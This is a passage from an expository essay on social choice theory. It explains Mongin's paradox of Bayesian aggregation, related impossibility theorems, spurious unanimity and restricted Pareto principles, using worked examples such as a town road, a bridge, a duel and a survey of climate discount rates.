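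### The comparison with Arrow

The best-known result of this kind is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow required a rule to work for every combination of rankings and to rank one option above another whenever every member strictly prefers it. He also required the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how the members rank those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that any such rule has a dictator, a member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

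Mongin and Pivato note that Hylland and Zeckhauser use conditions from social choice theory, Arrow's field, including a version of independence, and not Harsanyi's theorem. Arrow's theorem and Hylland and Zeckhauser's both require a rule to cover every combination of opinions, limit the information it can use for each part of its answer, and impose a Pareto condition. The shrinking blocs in the proof above also resemble a standard proof of Arrow's theorem, which starts with a group that can impose its preference and narrows it down to one person.

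The theorems differ in what the group may know about its members. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they can't reflect how much more one person cares about something than another does. Once a group can measure everyone's utilities on a common scale, it can add them up and no longer needs a dictator. Many people have taken this to be the main lesson of Arrow's theorem. Brandl's own rule, which adds up utilities rescaled to a common range, satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's independence condition.

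Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions allow the value rule to use utilities as numbers, and their proof doesn't rule out comparing them between people, but the comparisons don't help. Suppose the group adds up utilities on a common scale, and Judge 1 cares a hundred times as much about trade as Judge 2 does about quiet. The group then prefers trade, so its probability for E must be at least 0.8. Now suppose Judge 2 cares a hundred times as much as Judge 1. The group prefers quiet, so its probability must be at most 0.2. But the judges' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the belief rule must return the same probability. To avoid the contradiction, the group has to side with the same judge both times, which means ignoring how strong the judges' preferences are even though it has that information. In Harsanyi's setting, where everyone has the same probabilities, the group could use it.

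Like Arrow's theorem, this one depends on comparing what a rule does across many imaginary groups. The proof keeps the judges' beliefs fixed while changing their tastes, then does the reverse. A real council might object that it has only one set of members, with particular beliefs and tastes, and doesn't need a rule for anybody else.

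## Can any group with one probability and one utility function respect unanimous preferences?

Suppose we accept that objection. The council has two members with known opinions, and it now chooses its probabilities and utilities together. It must still rank options by expected utility, with one probability function and one utility function, but it can use any such pair. It looks for a pair that makes its ranking match its members' rankings wherever the members agree. Economists call this a "single-profile" problem because it concerns one list of opinions instead of every list that might occur.

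A group of two people can almost never respect all their unanimous preferences with one probability and one utility function, unless it copies one of them. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved this in 1989. Their theorem covers two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but who agree on which is better for at least one pair of certain outcomes. The only combinations of probabilities and utilities that fit all their shared strict preferences are then the two people's own.

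### Why two members have no middle ground

Mongin derives results of this kind algebraically in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, and we can draw the two-member case. In the earlier road example, the two judges give event E probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. They agree about some outcomes if, like Mongin, we count lotteries with known odds as outcomes. Both prefer the repair to a fair coin toss between trade and quiet, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them.

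Mark every option as a point on a sheet of paper, with Judge 1's expected utility measured to the right and Judge 2's measured upwards. The road is at (0.8, 0.8) and the repair is at (0.6, 0.6). If both judges are indifferent between two options, the options share a point, so under Pareto indifference the group's score depends only on the point. A fair coin toss between two options lies halfway between their points, and a group that uses expected utility must give it the average of their scores. A score that behaves like this everywhere rises at a constant rate in each direction, which means that (apart from a constant):

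group's score = a × Judge 1's score + b × Judge 2's score

If the group must also prefer whatever both judges prefer, neither a nor b can be negative. This is Harsanyi's formula again. It holds even though the judges disagree about E, because it only requires them to agree about the coin.

The trouble is that this sum must itself be an expected utility. With a and b both at ½, we can split it into what each consequence contributes in each state:

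| | If E happens | If E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Quiet | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Repair | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The road brings trade in E and quiet otherwise, so it scores 0.8 against the repair's 0.6, and the group builds it. But the group now prefers trade to quiet if drivers come into town, and the reverse if they go around. Neither judge's values depend on where the drivers go, and a group with one utility function would have to rank trade and quiet the same way in both states.

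Other weights don't help. Each state can be drawn as an arrow from zero whose horizontal length is the weight on Judge 1's utilities and whose vertical length is the weight on Judge 2's. With equal weights, the arrow for E ends at (0.4, 0.1) and the arrow for its opposite ends at (0.1, 0.4). An arrow's direction shows the relative weight of the two judges' utilities in that state, so a group with one utility function needs both arrows to point the same way. Changing a stretches or squeezes the drawing horizontally, and changing b does the same vertically. These changes can line up the arrows only if a or b is zero. If b is zero, both arrows lie along the horizontal axis with lengths in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, so the group has Judge 1's utilities and probabilities.

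If the judges agreed about E, the arrows would line up from the start. If they had the same utilities, the directions wouldn't matter.

The condition that the two people share some ranking rules out the following case. If trade and quiet were the only possible consequences, the judges' utilities would be exact opposites, so Judge 2's weight on quiet would subtract from Judge 1's weight on trade. If Judge 1 has a weight of 1 and Judge 2 a weight of 0.2, the net weight on trade is 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76 if E happens and 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 if it doesn't. This gives the same ranking as someone who wants trade and gives E a probability of 0.95. The ranking respects every unanimous preference without copying either judge, but only with a probability more extreme than either judge's.

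### Mongin's theorem for larger groups

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to groups of any size, using Savage's framework. He requires the members' probabilities or their utilities to be affinely independent. Utilities are affinely independent if no member's utility equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, where weights can be negative. In symbols, a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b = 0 holds for every consequence only if a₁, …, aₙ and b are all zero. The definition for probabilities is the same, except that the constant makes no difference.

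Under Pareto indifference alone, the results are:

- If the members' utilities are independent, the group's probabilities are those of some member.
- If the members' probabilities are independent, the group's utilities are those of some member, or the exact reverse of them.
- If both are independent, the group ranks all options as one member does, or in exactly the reverse order.

The reversals occur because Pareto indifference constrains the group only when every member is indifferent, so it doesn't distinguish a member's preference from its opposite. Weak Pareto removes the reversals.

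It may look odd that independent *values* produce a dictator over *beliefs*. The algebra in the 1998 paper on Bayesian experts shows why. Shift everyone's utilities so that some chosen consequence is worth zero. Harsanyi's formula then gives, for every state s and consequence x:

P(s)U(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x)

Each person's probabilities add up to one, so summing over the states gives U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ. Substituting this for U on the left and collecting terms gives:

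a₁[P(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + … + aₙ[P(s) − pₙ(s)]uₙ(x) = 0

If the utilities are independent, this sum is zero for every x only if every coefficient is zero. So each member either has no weight or has exactly the group's probabilities. In a panel of five where three people share the same probabilities, the group could adopt those probabilities and combine the three people's utilities, but it would have to give the other two members no weight. If no two members have identical probabilities, only one member can have any weight.

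Strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive. With independent utilities, a solution then exists only if all members have identical probabilities. With independent probabilities, it exists only if all members have the same utilities, apart from scale. Otherwise, even copying one member fails. For example, Judge 1 is indifferent between the repair and a lottery that gives a 60% chance of trade and a 40% chance of quiet, valuing both at 0.6. Judge 2 values the lottery at 0.4 and prefers the repair. Strong Pareto requires the group to choose the repair, but a group that copies Judge 1 is indifferent. Letting Judge 2 break ties would fix this case, but no single utility function can express a ranking in which Judge 2's values matter only when Judge 1 is exactly indifferent.

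Mongin reports that utilities are affinely independent exactly when, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries where that member prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. For Judge 2, the repair and the 60/40 lottery are such a pair. For Judge 1, the repair and a lottery with a 40% chance of trade are such a pair.

The test implies that people with independent values always share at least one preference. If one lottery mixes everyone's preferred lotteries from these pairs in equal shares, and another mixes the rejected ones in the same way, each member gains on their own pair and loses nothing on the others, so they all prefer the first mixture. Independent values therefore guarantee the shared ranking that Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had to assume.

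### How likely is independence in a real panel?

A group with one probability and one utility function can again respect unanimous preferences when its members' probabilities and utilities are both dependent. For example, Ada, Ben and Cora are judging the same road, and Cora's utilities are halfway between Ada's and Ben's. The three utility functions are therefore affinely dependent, so Cora is indifferent between two lotteries whenever Ada and Ben both are. Their probabilities are also dependent, as any three people's are when there are only two states.

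| | Ada | Ben | Cora | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | |
| Probability of E | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Utility of trade | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Utility of quiet | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Utility of repair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of the road | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The group's probabilities and utilities are ordinary weighted averages of the members', and they differ from every member's. The road's pooled score, 0.65 × 0.67 + 0.35 × 0.33, comes to 0.55, which is also the weighted average of the three members' scores. The same holds for every other option built from these consequences, because the covariance between beliefs and values is zero at these weights, so this group never overrides a unanimous preference.

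Avoiding the conflict this way means the group can't choose its weights freely. Equal weights would bring the conflict back. Cora gets twice Ben's weight because her opinions happen to offset the others' in the right way, and she would get it even if Ben knew more about roads. If she changed her probability from 0.8 to 0.55, the only nonnegative weights that would work give one person everything, and negative weights would break weak Pareto.

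The members of a panel can't have independent views if there are too many of them for the number of states and consequences. Three people, for example, can't have independent probabilities over two states or independent utilities over fewer than four consequences. With enough states and consequences, members' views are usually independent, because dependence requires their probabilities or utilities to satisfy an exact equation. If three judges each write down their own probabilities for five scenarios and utilities for six outcomes, their views will almost certainly be independent.

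Even dependence doesn't guarantee a compromise. Mongin (1993), in the working-paper version of *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, calls the constraint overdetermined, because the group's probabilities and its utilities must both be affine combinations of the members'. With S states and C consequences, a compromise needs more than (S − 1) × (C − 2) members, by a count of the equations, unless their opinions are related in some special way. With five states and six consequences, that is more than 16 people. A panel of ten would necessarily have dependent beliefs and dependent values, but would usually still have no solution other than copying one member.

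So a panel that a town or a company might convene can easily meet the algebraic condition, and even trivial differences can be enough. Two judges who give E probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501 count as disagreeing, and Mongin's theorem applies to them exactly as it does to the judges at 0.2 and 0.8. The small margin of error that Nascimento found for members with similar tastes holds even under Mongin's independence assumptions. How much the impossibility matters to a particular panel depends on how far apart its members are, which affine independence doesn't measure.

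### When choices don't separate beliefs from values

All of this assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which is often false. Mongin mentions the textbook case, in which the two states are a person living and that person dying. In the 1998 paper he considers an insurer who wants to launch a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit probabilities from his panel of experts, so he asks them to rank the possible versions of the policy and tries to build his own ranking from theirs.

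If utilities can vary with the state, an expert's rankings aren't enough to separate their beliefs from their values. Almost any probabilities will fit a person's choices if we adjust the utilities to compensate, as with Marta's doubled weight on a flood.

The conflict disappears if the group's utilities may depend on E, because the average of the two judges' scores, which no single utility function could express, is then an expected utility. For instance, the group might give E a probability of 0.5 and value trade, repair and quiet at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 if E happens, and at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 if it doesn't. It could instead give E a probability of 0.8, with utilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 if E happens and 0.5, 1.5 and 2 if it doesn't. Both versions lead to the same choices and satisfy even strong Pareto.

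But then the group has no definite probability for E. Mongin concludes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". Bayesianism here is the view that people should have definite probabilities and choose by expected utility. The group's tastes are also hard to defend. It wants trade only if drivers come into town, although both judges' values are the same wherever the drivers go.

Recovering definite probabilities requires information beyond ordinary choices. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people what they would prefer if they held certain stated probabilities. Suppose Marta's real choices show that she cares three times as much about an extra $100 in a flood as in a dry winter. That could reflect her beliefs, her needs or both. Suppose she also says that if she thought the two equally likely, she would care twice as much. Her needs then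 account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.5 must come from her beliefs, so her odds on a flood are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6.

Mongin worries that people may attach no meaning to the preferences they would have under probabilities they don't hold. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, instead use a hypothetical option in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. This method also relies on hypothetical choices.

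Once such a method fixes everyone's probabilities, most of the conflict returns. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane found that a compromise between two people exists only under very restrictive conditions. Mongin's version for two people assumes that the group respects their shared hypothetical preferences as well as their actual ones. It follows that for each state, either the group's probability equals one of the two people's, or everyone's utilities in that state are the same apart from scale.

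With more members, the restrictions may apply to some states and not others. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers, one adventurous and one quiet. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and doesn't care whether they picnic or swim, while the quiet one cares only about the choice between a picnic and a swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four activities they do. Their values are independent in good weather, so if there are several kinds of good weather in the forecast, the group must adopt one member's relative probabilities for them. This requirement doesn't apply to bad weather.

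A group of three can avoid even these local dictators. In another of Mongin's examples there are three states, and each expert rules out a different one and gives the other two a probability of ½ each. The group gives every state ⅓ and obeys Pareto indifference, although neither its probabilities nor its utilities match any expert's. As with Ada, Ben and Cora, this works because the experts' utilities are dependent, here within each state. Mongin thinks state-dependent utility neither restores the paradox in full nor offers a general way out of it.

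### Members who are unsure of their own probabilities

Another possible way to avoid the conflict is to stop requiring people to have exact probabilities, since small differences between their beliefs might then not matter. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, examines this idea for people who find some probabilities more plausible than others.

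In his model, each person has a penalty c(p) for every probability distribution p. A person's most plausible distributions have a penalty of zero, and less plausible ones have higher penalties. The person ranks option f at least as high as option g only if, for every p,

(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p)

An implausible p has a large penalty, so it rarely prevents the person from ranking f at least as high as g. A person may leave some pairs of options unranked, and their rankings needn't be transitive. The group has preferences of the same kind. If every penalty is either zero or infinite, each person simply has a set of probabilities, which is the case Danan and colleagues studied in 2016. Nakamura also assumes that each member has a pair of outcomes that only they care about, which is the separating-pair test again.

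He shows that under the Pareto principle, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The group's penalty for each p must also be at least as large as each member's penalty times that member's weight.

This follows from the private pairs of outcomes. When two options involve only Judge 1's pair, everyone else is indifferent, so the group has to go along with her. If the group took some probability more seriously than she does, one could build an option that does badly only under that probability and that she would accept but the group wouldn't. So the group must discount whatever she discounts, in proportion to her weight, and the same is true for everyone who has any weight.

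These demands are compatible only if there is some distribution that no one with positive weight penalizes. Suppose Judge 1's penalty for a probability p of event E is the distance between p and 0.50, and Judge 2's is the distance between p and 0.51, so each finds the other's preferred probability almost as plausible as their own. With weights of ½ each, the group's penalty would have to be at least 0.0025 everywhere, even at 0.505. But a group with a positive penalty everywhere would rank a sure outcome at least as high as a slightly better one. The model therefore requires the penalty to be zero somewhere, which means one judge must have a weight of zero.

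This is stricter than Danan and colleagues' result for plain sets, where the members need only share some distribution. In Nakamura's model they must share a *most* plausible one, so it isn't enough for two people to both find a probability of 55% plausible. He points out that the same condition appears in work on markets by Luca Rigotti, Chris Shannon and Tomasz Strzalecki. When the total to be shared is certain, traders with related preferences can reach an efficient allocation without betting against each other only if they share a most plausible belief.

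The conflict is worse if the group must also be as hesitant as its members. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* considers people with plain sets of probabilities and adds the requirement that whenever the group ranks f at least as high as g, at least one member does too. The group's set of probabilities must then be small enough for it to follow its members whenever they agree, as the usual Pareto principle requires, but large enough for it to leave open the questions that all its members leave open. Under both requirements, the group can take everyone's tastes into account only if all the members hold the same single probability distribution. If they all hold the same set of several distributions, one member has to supply both the group's beliefs and its tastes.

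The condition in Nakamura's theorem is necessary but not sufficient. In one of his examples, two people with identical penalties are both indifferent between two options, but a group that meets the condition does not share their indifference. The condition becomes sufficient if the group's preferences are transitive and the group considers only distributions that every member with nonzero weight finds most plausible.

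## Does unanimity bind a group when its members agree for opposite reasons?

Under the theorems, every unanimous preference constrains the group equally. The two judges who want the new road for opposite reasons constrain their group as much as two judges with the same forecast and tastes would. But the impossibility proofs depend on cases like the road, so if a group may disregard that kind of agreement, its conflict with the Pareto principle looks much less serious.

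Mongin argued that it may. In 1997 he wrote the paper that named spurious unanimity, and it influenced other work for almost twenty years before the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published it in 2016.

### Why a shared preference might not be a reason

Mongin thinks the Pareto principle gets much of its appeal from its resemblance to other ideas, including democracy and welfare. If everyone votes for a candidate, that decision counts, but it needn't reveal a unanimous preference, because some voters may have acted strategically and liked another candidate better. Making everyone better off is a strong argument for an option, but people sometimes prefer what is worse for them, like a smoker who would be better off stopping and prefers to go on. Tastes don't justify the principle either. A person's taste for reading over gymnastics doesn't show that they should read more or that libraries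 deserve more money, and Mongin doesn't see why a taste would justify such conclusions when everybody happens to share it.

Without these supports, the principle holds that the group should rank A above B simply because every member prefers A. Mongin makes three claims about any version of it that someone could defend:

- The group must have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
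- The members' preferences between the options are not in themselves such reasons.
- The group may draw its reasons only from the members' preferences and the members' reasons for them.

The last claim reflects the individualism behind the Pareto principle, under which a group can't add considerations of its own. Together, the claims imply that the group's reasons must come from its members. If the members share the same reasons, the group can adopt them. If their reasons conflict, the group has no permitted way to choose between them, so the shared preference doesn't bind it.

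Mongin illustrates this with a bridge between two countries. L is poor but not miserable, with old crafts, gentle farming and a peaceful way of life. Its neighbour T has grown rich quickly, at the expense of its traditions and environment. Some people in L expect a bridge to bring in a flood of T's products, people and techniques, and they look forward to the end of what they see as L's backward ways. The others think L is too small to interest T's businesses, so they expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient without disturbing the traditions they value. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of L agree, and they all do. Mongin claims that their agreement carries no normative weight and that the organisation shouldn't use it to justify the funding.

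The bridge is a good idea if either group is right about everything. If the modernisers are, it ends a way of life that deserves to end, and if the traditionalists are, it does no harm and some good. But neither group has to be right about everything. Whether T's businesses will come is a question of fact, and whether L's traditions are worth keeping is a question of value, so each group could be right about one and wrong about the other.

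| | Traditions are a burden | Traditions are worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| T's businesses will come | Bridge is very good (modernisers' view) | Bridge is a disaster |
| T's businesses won't come | Bridge is slightly good | Bridge is slightly good (traditionalists' view) |

Nobody in L believes in the top right cell, but it combines one group's forecast with the other group's values, and the observer has no obvious reason to rule it out. Separate pooling gives weight to such mixed cases, as it did with the road. The argument that the bridge is good whoever is right therefore works only if each group's beliefs and values must be accepted or rejected together.

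In Mongin's view, spurious unanimity commits the observer neither to the members' shared preference nor to its opposite, because their conflicting reasons don't settle the question. He therefore doesn't conclude that the organisation should refuse to build. Separate pooling, however, always returns an answer, and here it chooses the repair over the road. Mongin's argument removes an objection to that choice, but it doesn't show that the repair is better.

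Mongin's argument has an advantage over the theorems because it doesn't assume that the group ranks options by expected utility. Anyone who uses the theorems against the Pareto principle must first defend that assumption. His argument also doesn't assume that anyone is irrational, since every person in L can give a coherent account of their preference. He admits that it is less sharp than a mathematical result.

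The argument depends on how we describe people's reasons. Both judges could say they want the road because it will probably bring what they value, and then their reasons sound the same. Mongin accepts that people might agree on some other rationale, but he works within expected utility theory, where only probabilities and utilities can justify a preference. Even then, two people hardly ever share exactly the same probabilities and utilities, so if any difference made unanimity spurious, almost none would be genuine. Any restricted Pareto principle therefore needs a threshold for how much difference makes unanimity spurious.

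The claim that preferences aren't reasons can also be challenged. Someone who believes that people's wishes deserve respect, whatever their reasons, would reject it, and the rest of the argument would then fail.

### Opposite reasons without any uncertainty

Many economists who reject the ex ante Pareto principle keep the ex post version. Mongin calls them the ex post school and names Peter Hammond as an example. They accept unanimity once people agree on the probabilities. Mongin thinks they should question it even then, because people can also agree for opposite reasons when they know exactly what will happen.

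In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy L's traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the traditions gone but would rather the poor stayed poor, because they expect better-off people to demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable but would like to keep the traditions. Both groups support the bridge because each cares more about the consequence it likes than the one it dislikes.

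Mongin thinks this agreement is not enough reason for the observer to endorse the bridge. The observer has to decide whether the two consequences are good or bad on the whole, and the Pareto principle does not help with that. The observer might still favour the bridge, but only by accepting either the cynics' reasons or the sentimentalists', since nobody can accept both.

Pooling value weights causes no conflict in this version. Suppose the cynics give the end of the traditions a weight of +3 and comfort for the poor −1, while the sentimentalists give them −1 and +3. Each group's total for the bridge is +2. Averaging the weights gives +1 for each consequence, which also totals +2, because averaging and adding can be done in either order. The conflict in the road example came from multiplying averages. So agreement can be spurious in Mongin's sense even when pooling gives the same preference.

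He also thinks a criticism that John Broome and others make of the ex post school has some force. Decision theory treats a consequence as final, but a consequence such as "a dry town that has paid for a barrier" has an uncertain future of its own. If people's agreement about uncertain options lacks authority, their agreement about consequences may lack it too.

### The duel, and the charge of paternalism

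Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who have agreed to duel at dawn, though either may still back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. With these utilities, a man wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. At exactly 85%, the duel's expected utility for each man is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10.

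The men's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to at least 170%. If they agreed on the odds, whatever those were, their expected utilities would add up to −4, so at least one of them would back down. Gilboa and colleagues say that the men's disagreements over beliefs and tastes "cancel out", and they see no compelling reason for society to adopt the resulting preference. Like Mongin, they limit their conclusion. They argue only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

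If everyone affected consents to something, a group that forbids it seems to be treating them like children. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, examines this objection with the case of two people who would share equally in the profits of an investment. It pays back ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. The investors have the same goal and disagree only about the facts.

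| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Both | Expected return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One investor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | $0.90 |
| The other investor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | $0.90 |
| Pooled, event by event | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $2.50 |

Each investor expects to lose money, but the group would invest if it used the pooled probabilities. Linear pooling over all the joint outcomes would avoid this, since both investors give a 9% probability to the two events happening together. But the group would then give each event a probability of 50% and both together only 9%, as if one event made the other less likely, which neither investor believes.

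Nehring assumes that the investors already know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss. Otherwise, they might hold different pieces of evidence that together justify a choice neither would make alone, and that would explain overruling them. But if they have already shared everything, anyone who insists that 25% is the right probability is telling both investors that they ought to believe something they have considered and rejected. Nehring sees this as a classic paternalist argument, because it overrides people's preferences on the ground that they formed them badly.

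The paternalist can appeal to a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal. So if the investors ought to have started from the same probabilities, their lasting disagreement shows that at least one of them has reasoned badly. The same applies to the duellists once their levels of confidence are common knowledge between them.

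Nehring gives two replies in defence of the Pareto principle. On the "pluralist" defence, rational people can start from different probabilities, so disagreement isn't evidence of a mistake. On the "liberal" defence, disagreement may be evidence of a mistake, but people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. Nehring expects most economists to side with the investors.

These defences are incomplete. Society refuses to honour some preferences, and Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's observation that people may not sell themselves to consume more now. A right to act on one's own beliefs also differs from a claim that the result is good. We can let the duellists fight without thinking the duel is better than no duel, and Gilboa and colleagues seem to take this position. The distinction is harder to apply to a bridge or a road, because somebody has to decide on behalf of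 everyone who lives near it.

### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Nehring therefore argues that the case for following a group's unanimous preference depends on whose interests are at stake. It is strong when members decide about their own affairs, which he calls shared self-interest, and weak when they decide on someone else's behalf, which he calls shared responsibility.

Suppose the two investors are instead trustees managing a child's inheritance. They have no legitimate stake of their own, so their preferences about the investment matter only as information about what would be good for the child. The liberal defence fails, because trustees aren't free to make mistakes with somebody else's money. The pluralist defence also loses its force, because the 25% is now the belief the group should act on, and neither trustee has to accept it as their own.

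Nehring thinks a group doesn't always have to accept a probability on which all its members agree, such as the 9% chance of success that both trustees give. Each trustee worked out 9% from opinions about the two separate events, so it adds no evidence to those opinions. The 9% also depends on which trustee holds which opinions. If one trustee had given both events 90% and the other had given both 10%, the group would have had the same opinions about each event, but the trustees would have put the chance of success at 81% and 1%. If the events are independent, Nehring sees no reason why that difference should affect the decision.

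This leads to what Nehring calls a paradox. A single trustee who gives the investment a 9% chance acts responsibly by declining it, but two trustees who both give it 9% may act responsibly by investing, although neither knows anything that the other doesn't. His tentative explanation is that a group with a shared responsibility becomes an agent of its own, with beliefs that aren't simply those of its members.

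A court case shows the same pattern without probabilities. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which requires that he had a duty of care, that he was negligent and that his negligence caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of the three requirements and accepts the other two. All three would therefore deny damages, but each requirement has a two-to-one majority, so a panel that votes on the requirements awards them. Judges decide for others, so on Nehring's view their unanimous verdict doesn't automatically prevail. The panel could also avoid the problem here by accepting a requirement only when more than two-thirds of its members do. But Nehring proves that no such adjustment works for more complicated legal tests unless one judge dictates the outcome.

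Someone who consults advisers has even less reason to treat their agreement as final. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two experts agree on conflicting grounds. A safe project is worth 0.5 whatever happens, while a risky one is worth 0, 0.5 or 1 in a bad, neutral or good state. One expert is certain of the neutral state, and the other expects the bad state or the good one with equal probability. Both value each project at 0.5, so a decision maker who follows them must be indifferent. Bommier and colleagues think the decision maker may reasonably choose the safe project because the experts disagree so much about the risky one. Linear pooling doesn't support that choice, because it gives the three states probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which still makes the risky project worth 0.5.

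The town's two judges fall between the investors and the trustees. They decide for a whole town, so their agreement on the road resembles the trustees', but they disagree about what is good for the town as well as about the facts. If they are acting on their own preferences, some of the objection to overruling the investors also applies to them, but little of it does if they are trying to judge what the town would value. Nehring leaves open how to treat groups that have both a stake and a responsibility, which probably includes most councils and committees.

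### Economists and philosophers on climate policy

People do agree for different reasons in real policy debates. Governments use a social discount rate to compare the present costs of cutting emissions with the later benefits. The rate is the percentage by which they reduce the value of a benefit for each year it lies in the future. When the Trump administration recalculated the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, raising the rate from 3% to 7% made the estimate seven times smaller.

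Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found that both professions support a discount rate of 2%. A working-paper version, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, compares the answers of 29 philosophers with those of 197 economists from an earlier survey by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues. The mean recommended rate was 2.27% in both groups. About 77% of the economists were comfortable with 2%, as were all but one of the philosophers who answered the question.

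The survey also covered the parts from which a standard formula builds the rate:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the discount for lateness alone, η measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The median δ was zero for philosophers and 0.5% for economists, and the two groups' answers differed significantly. Philosophers had a somewhat higher median η, 1.3 against 1.0, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The philosophers also put more weight on what is owed to future generations than on market interest rates.

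The economists' and philosophers' comments differed more than their numbers did. Economists mostly proposed refinements to the formula, for instance to handle uncertainty, while philosophers more often questioned the whole approach and wrote about rights and duties. Even the reasons given for a positive δ differed. One economist suggested about 0.2% for the risk of catastrophe, and one philosopher appealed to a Confucian idea of love that is stronger for those closer to us.

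Nesje and colleagues put each profession's median values of δ and η into a well-known climate model. The philosophers' medians were 0.075% and 1.25, and the economists' were 0.5% and 1. Both pairs led to warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century and a cost of slightly more than $200 for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

Only 15 of the philosophers gave any numbers, and only 10 gave both values for the model, so a real difference between the professions could easily have gone unnoticed. The matching results also compare typical members of two groups, and there was plenty of disagreement within each group, which is far from the strict unanimity in the theorems.

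Ben Groom, one of the researchers, said in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that agreement on policy outcomes "builds academic expert consensus". Mongin would presumably first want to know why the experts agree. Some respondents doubted that expert agreement should settle the matter at all. One philosopher wrote that no small group of people is qualified to make such value judgements and that the rate should come from political deliberation.

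The reasons matter because they show when the agreement would end. If growth is 1.7% a year, the economists' average forecast, both median pairs give a discount rate of 2.2%. With no growth, the philosophers' pair gives 0.075% and the economists' gives 0.5%, so a benefit a hundred years away would keep about 93% of its value on the philosophers' numbers and 61% on the economists'. Several respondents thought that growth might stop or turn negative. A government that knew only that both groups liked 2% would not know that they would disagree in that case.

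Averaging δ and η separately would preserve the agreement if everyone used the same growth forecast, as with the cynics and sentimentalists, because the formula would then be linear in δ and η. But when forecasts differ, averaging can produce a rate that nobody recommended, because the formula multiplies η by g. Suppose two advisers both set δ at zero. One expects growth of 1% and sets η at 2, while the other expects 2% and sets η at 1. Both recommend a discount rate of 2%, but averaging their values of η and g separately gives 1.5 × 1.5% = 2.25%.

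## Which weaker forms of unanimity are compatible with separate pooling?

If a group may disregard unanimous preferences that its members hold for opposite reasons, it can adopt a restricted Pareto principle that binds it only in other cases. In his paper on spurious unanimity, Mongin considered a principle under which a unanimous preference binds the group only if the members also agree about which events are more probable and which consequences are better. He noted that this restriction blocks the impossibility proof, so the group can pool its members' opinions without copying any one member. Other economists have restricted the principle differently, and each restriction permits different methods of pooling.

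### Agreement on the relevant probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues restrict unanimity based only on members' beliefs. They call an option a lottery if all members agree on the probability of each of its possible consequences, even if they disagree about other events or about how good the consequences are. Their condition is that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

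Gilboa and colleagues assume, as Mongin did in 1995, that the members and the group all maximise expected utility in Savage's framework. They prove that the group meets the condition if and only if its probabilities and utilities are both weighted sums of its members':

- P = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ, where the weights add up to one
- U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, apart from a constant

The formula for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because lotteries in this sense behave like his. The formula for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition concerns only events whose probabilities the members agree on, yet it also determines how the group must assign probabilities to events on which they disagree.

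1. *If every member gives an event a probability of ½, so does the group.* Suppose the group gave it more than ½. Take two consequences, x and y, of which the group prefers x. One option yields x if the event happens and y otherwise, and another option does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between them, but the group prefers the first, which breaks the condition.
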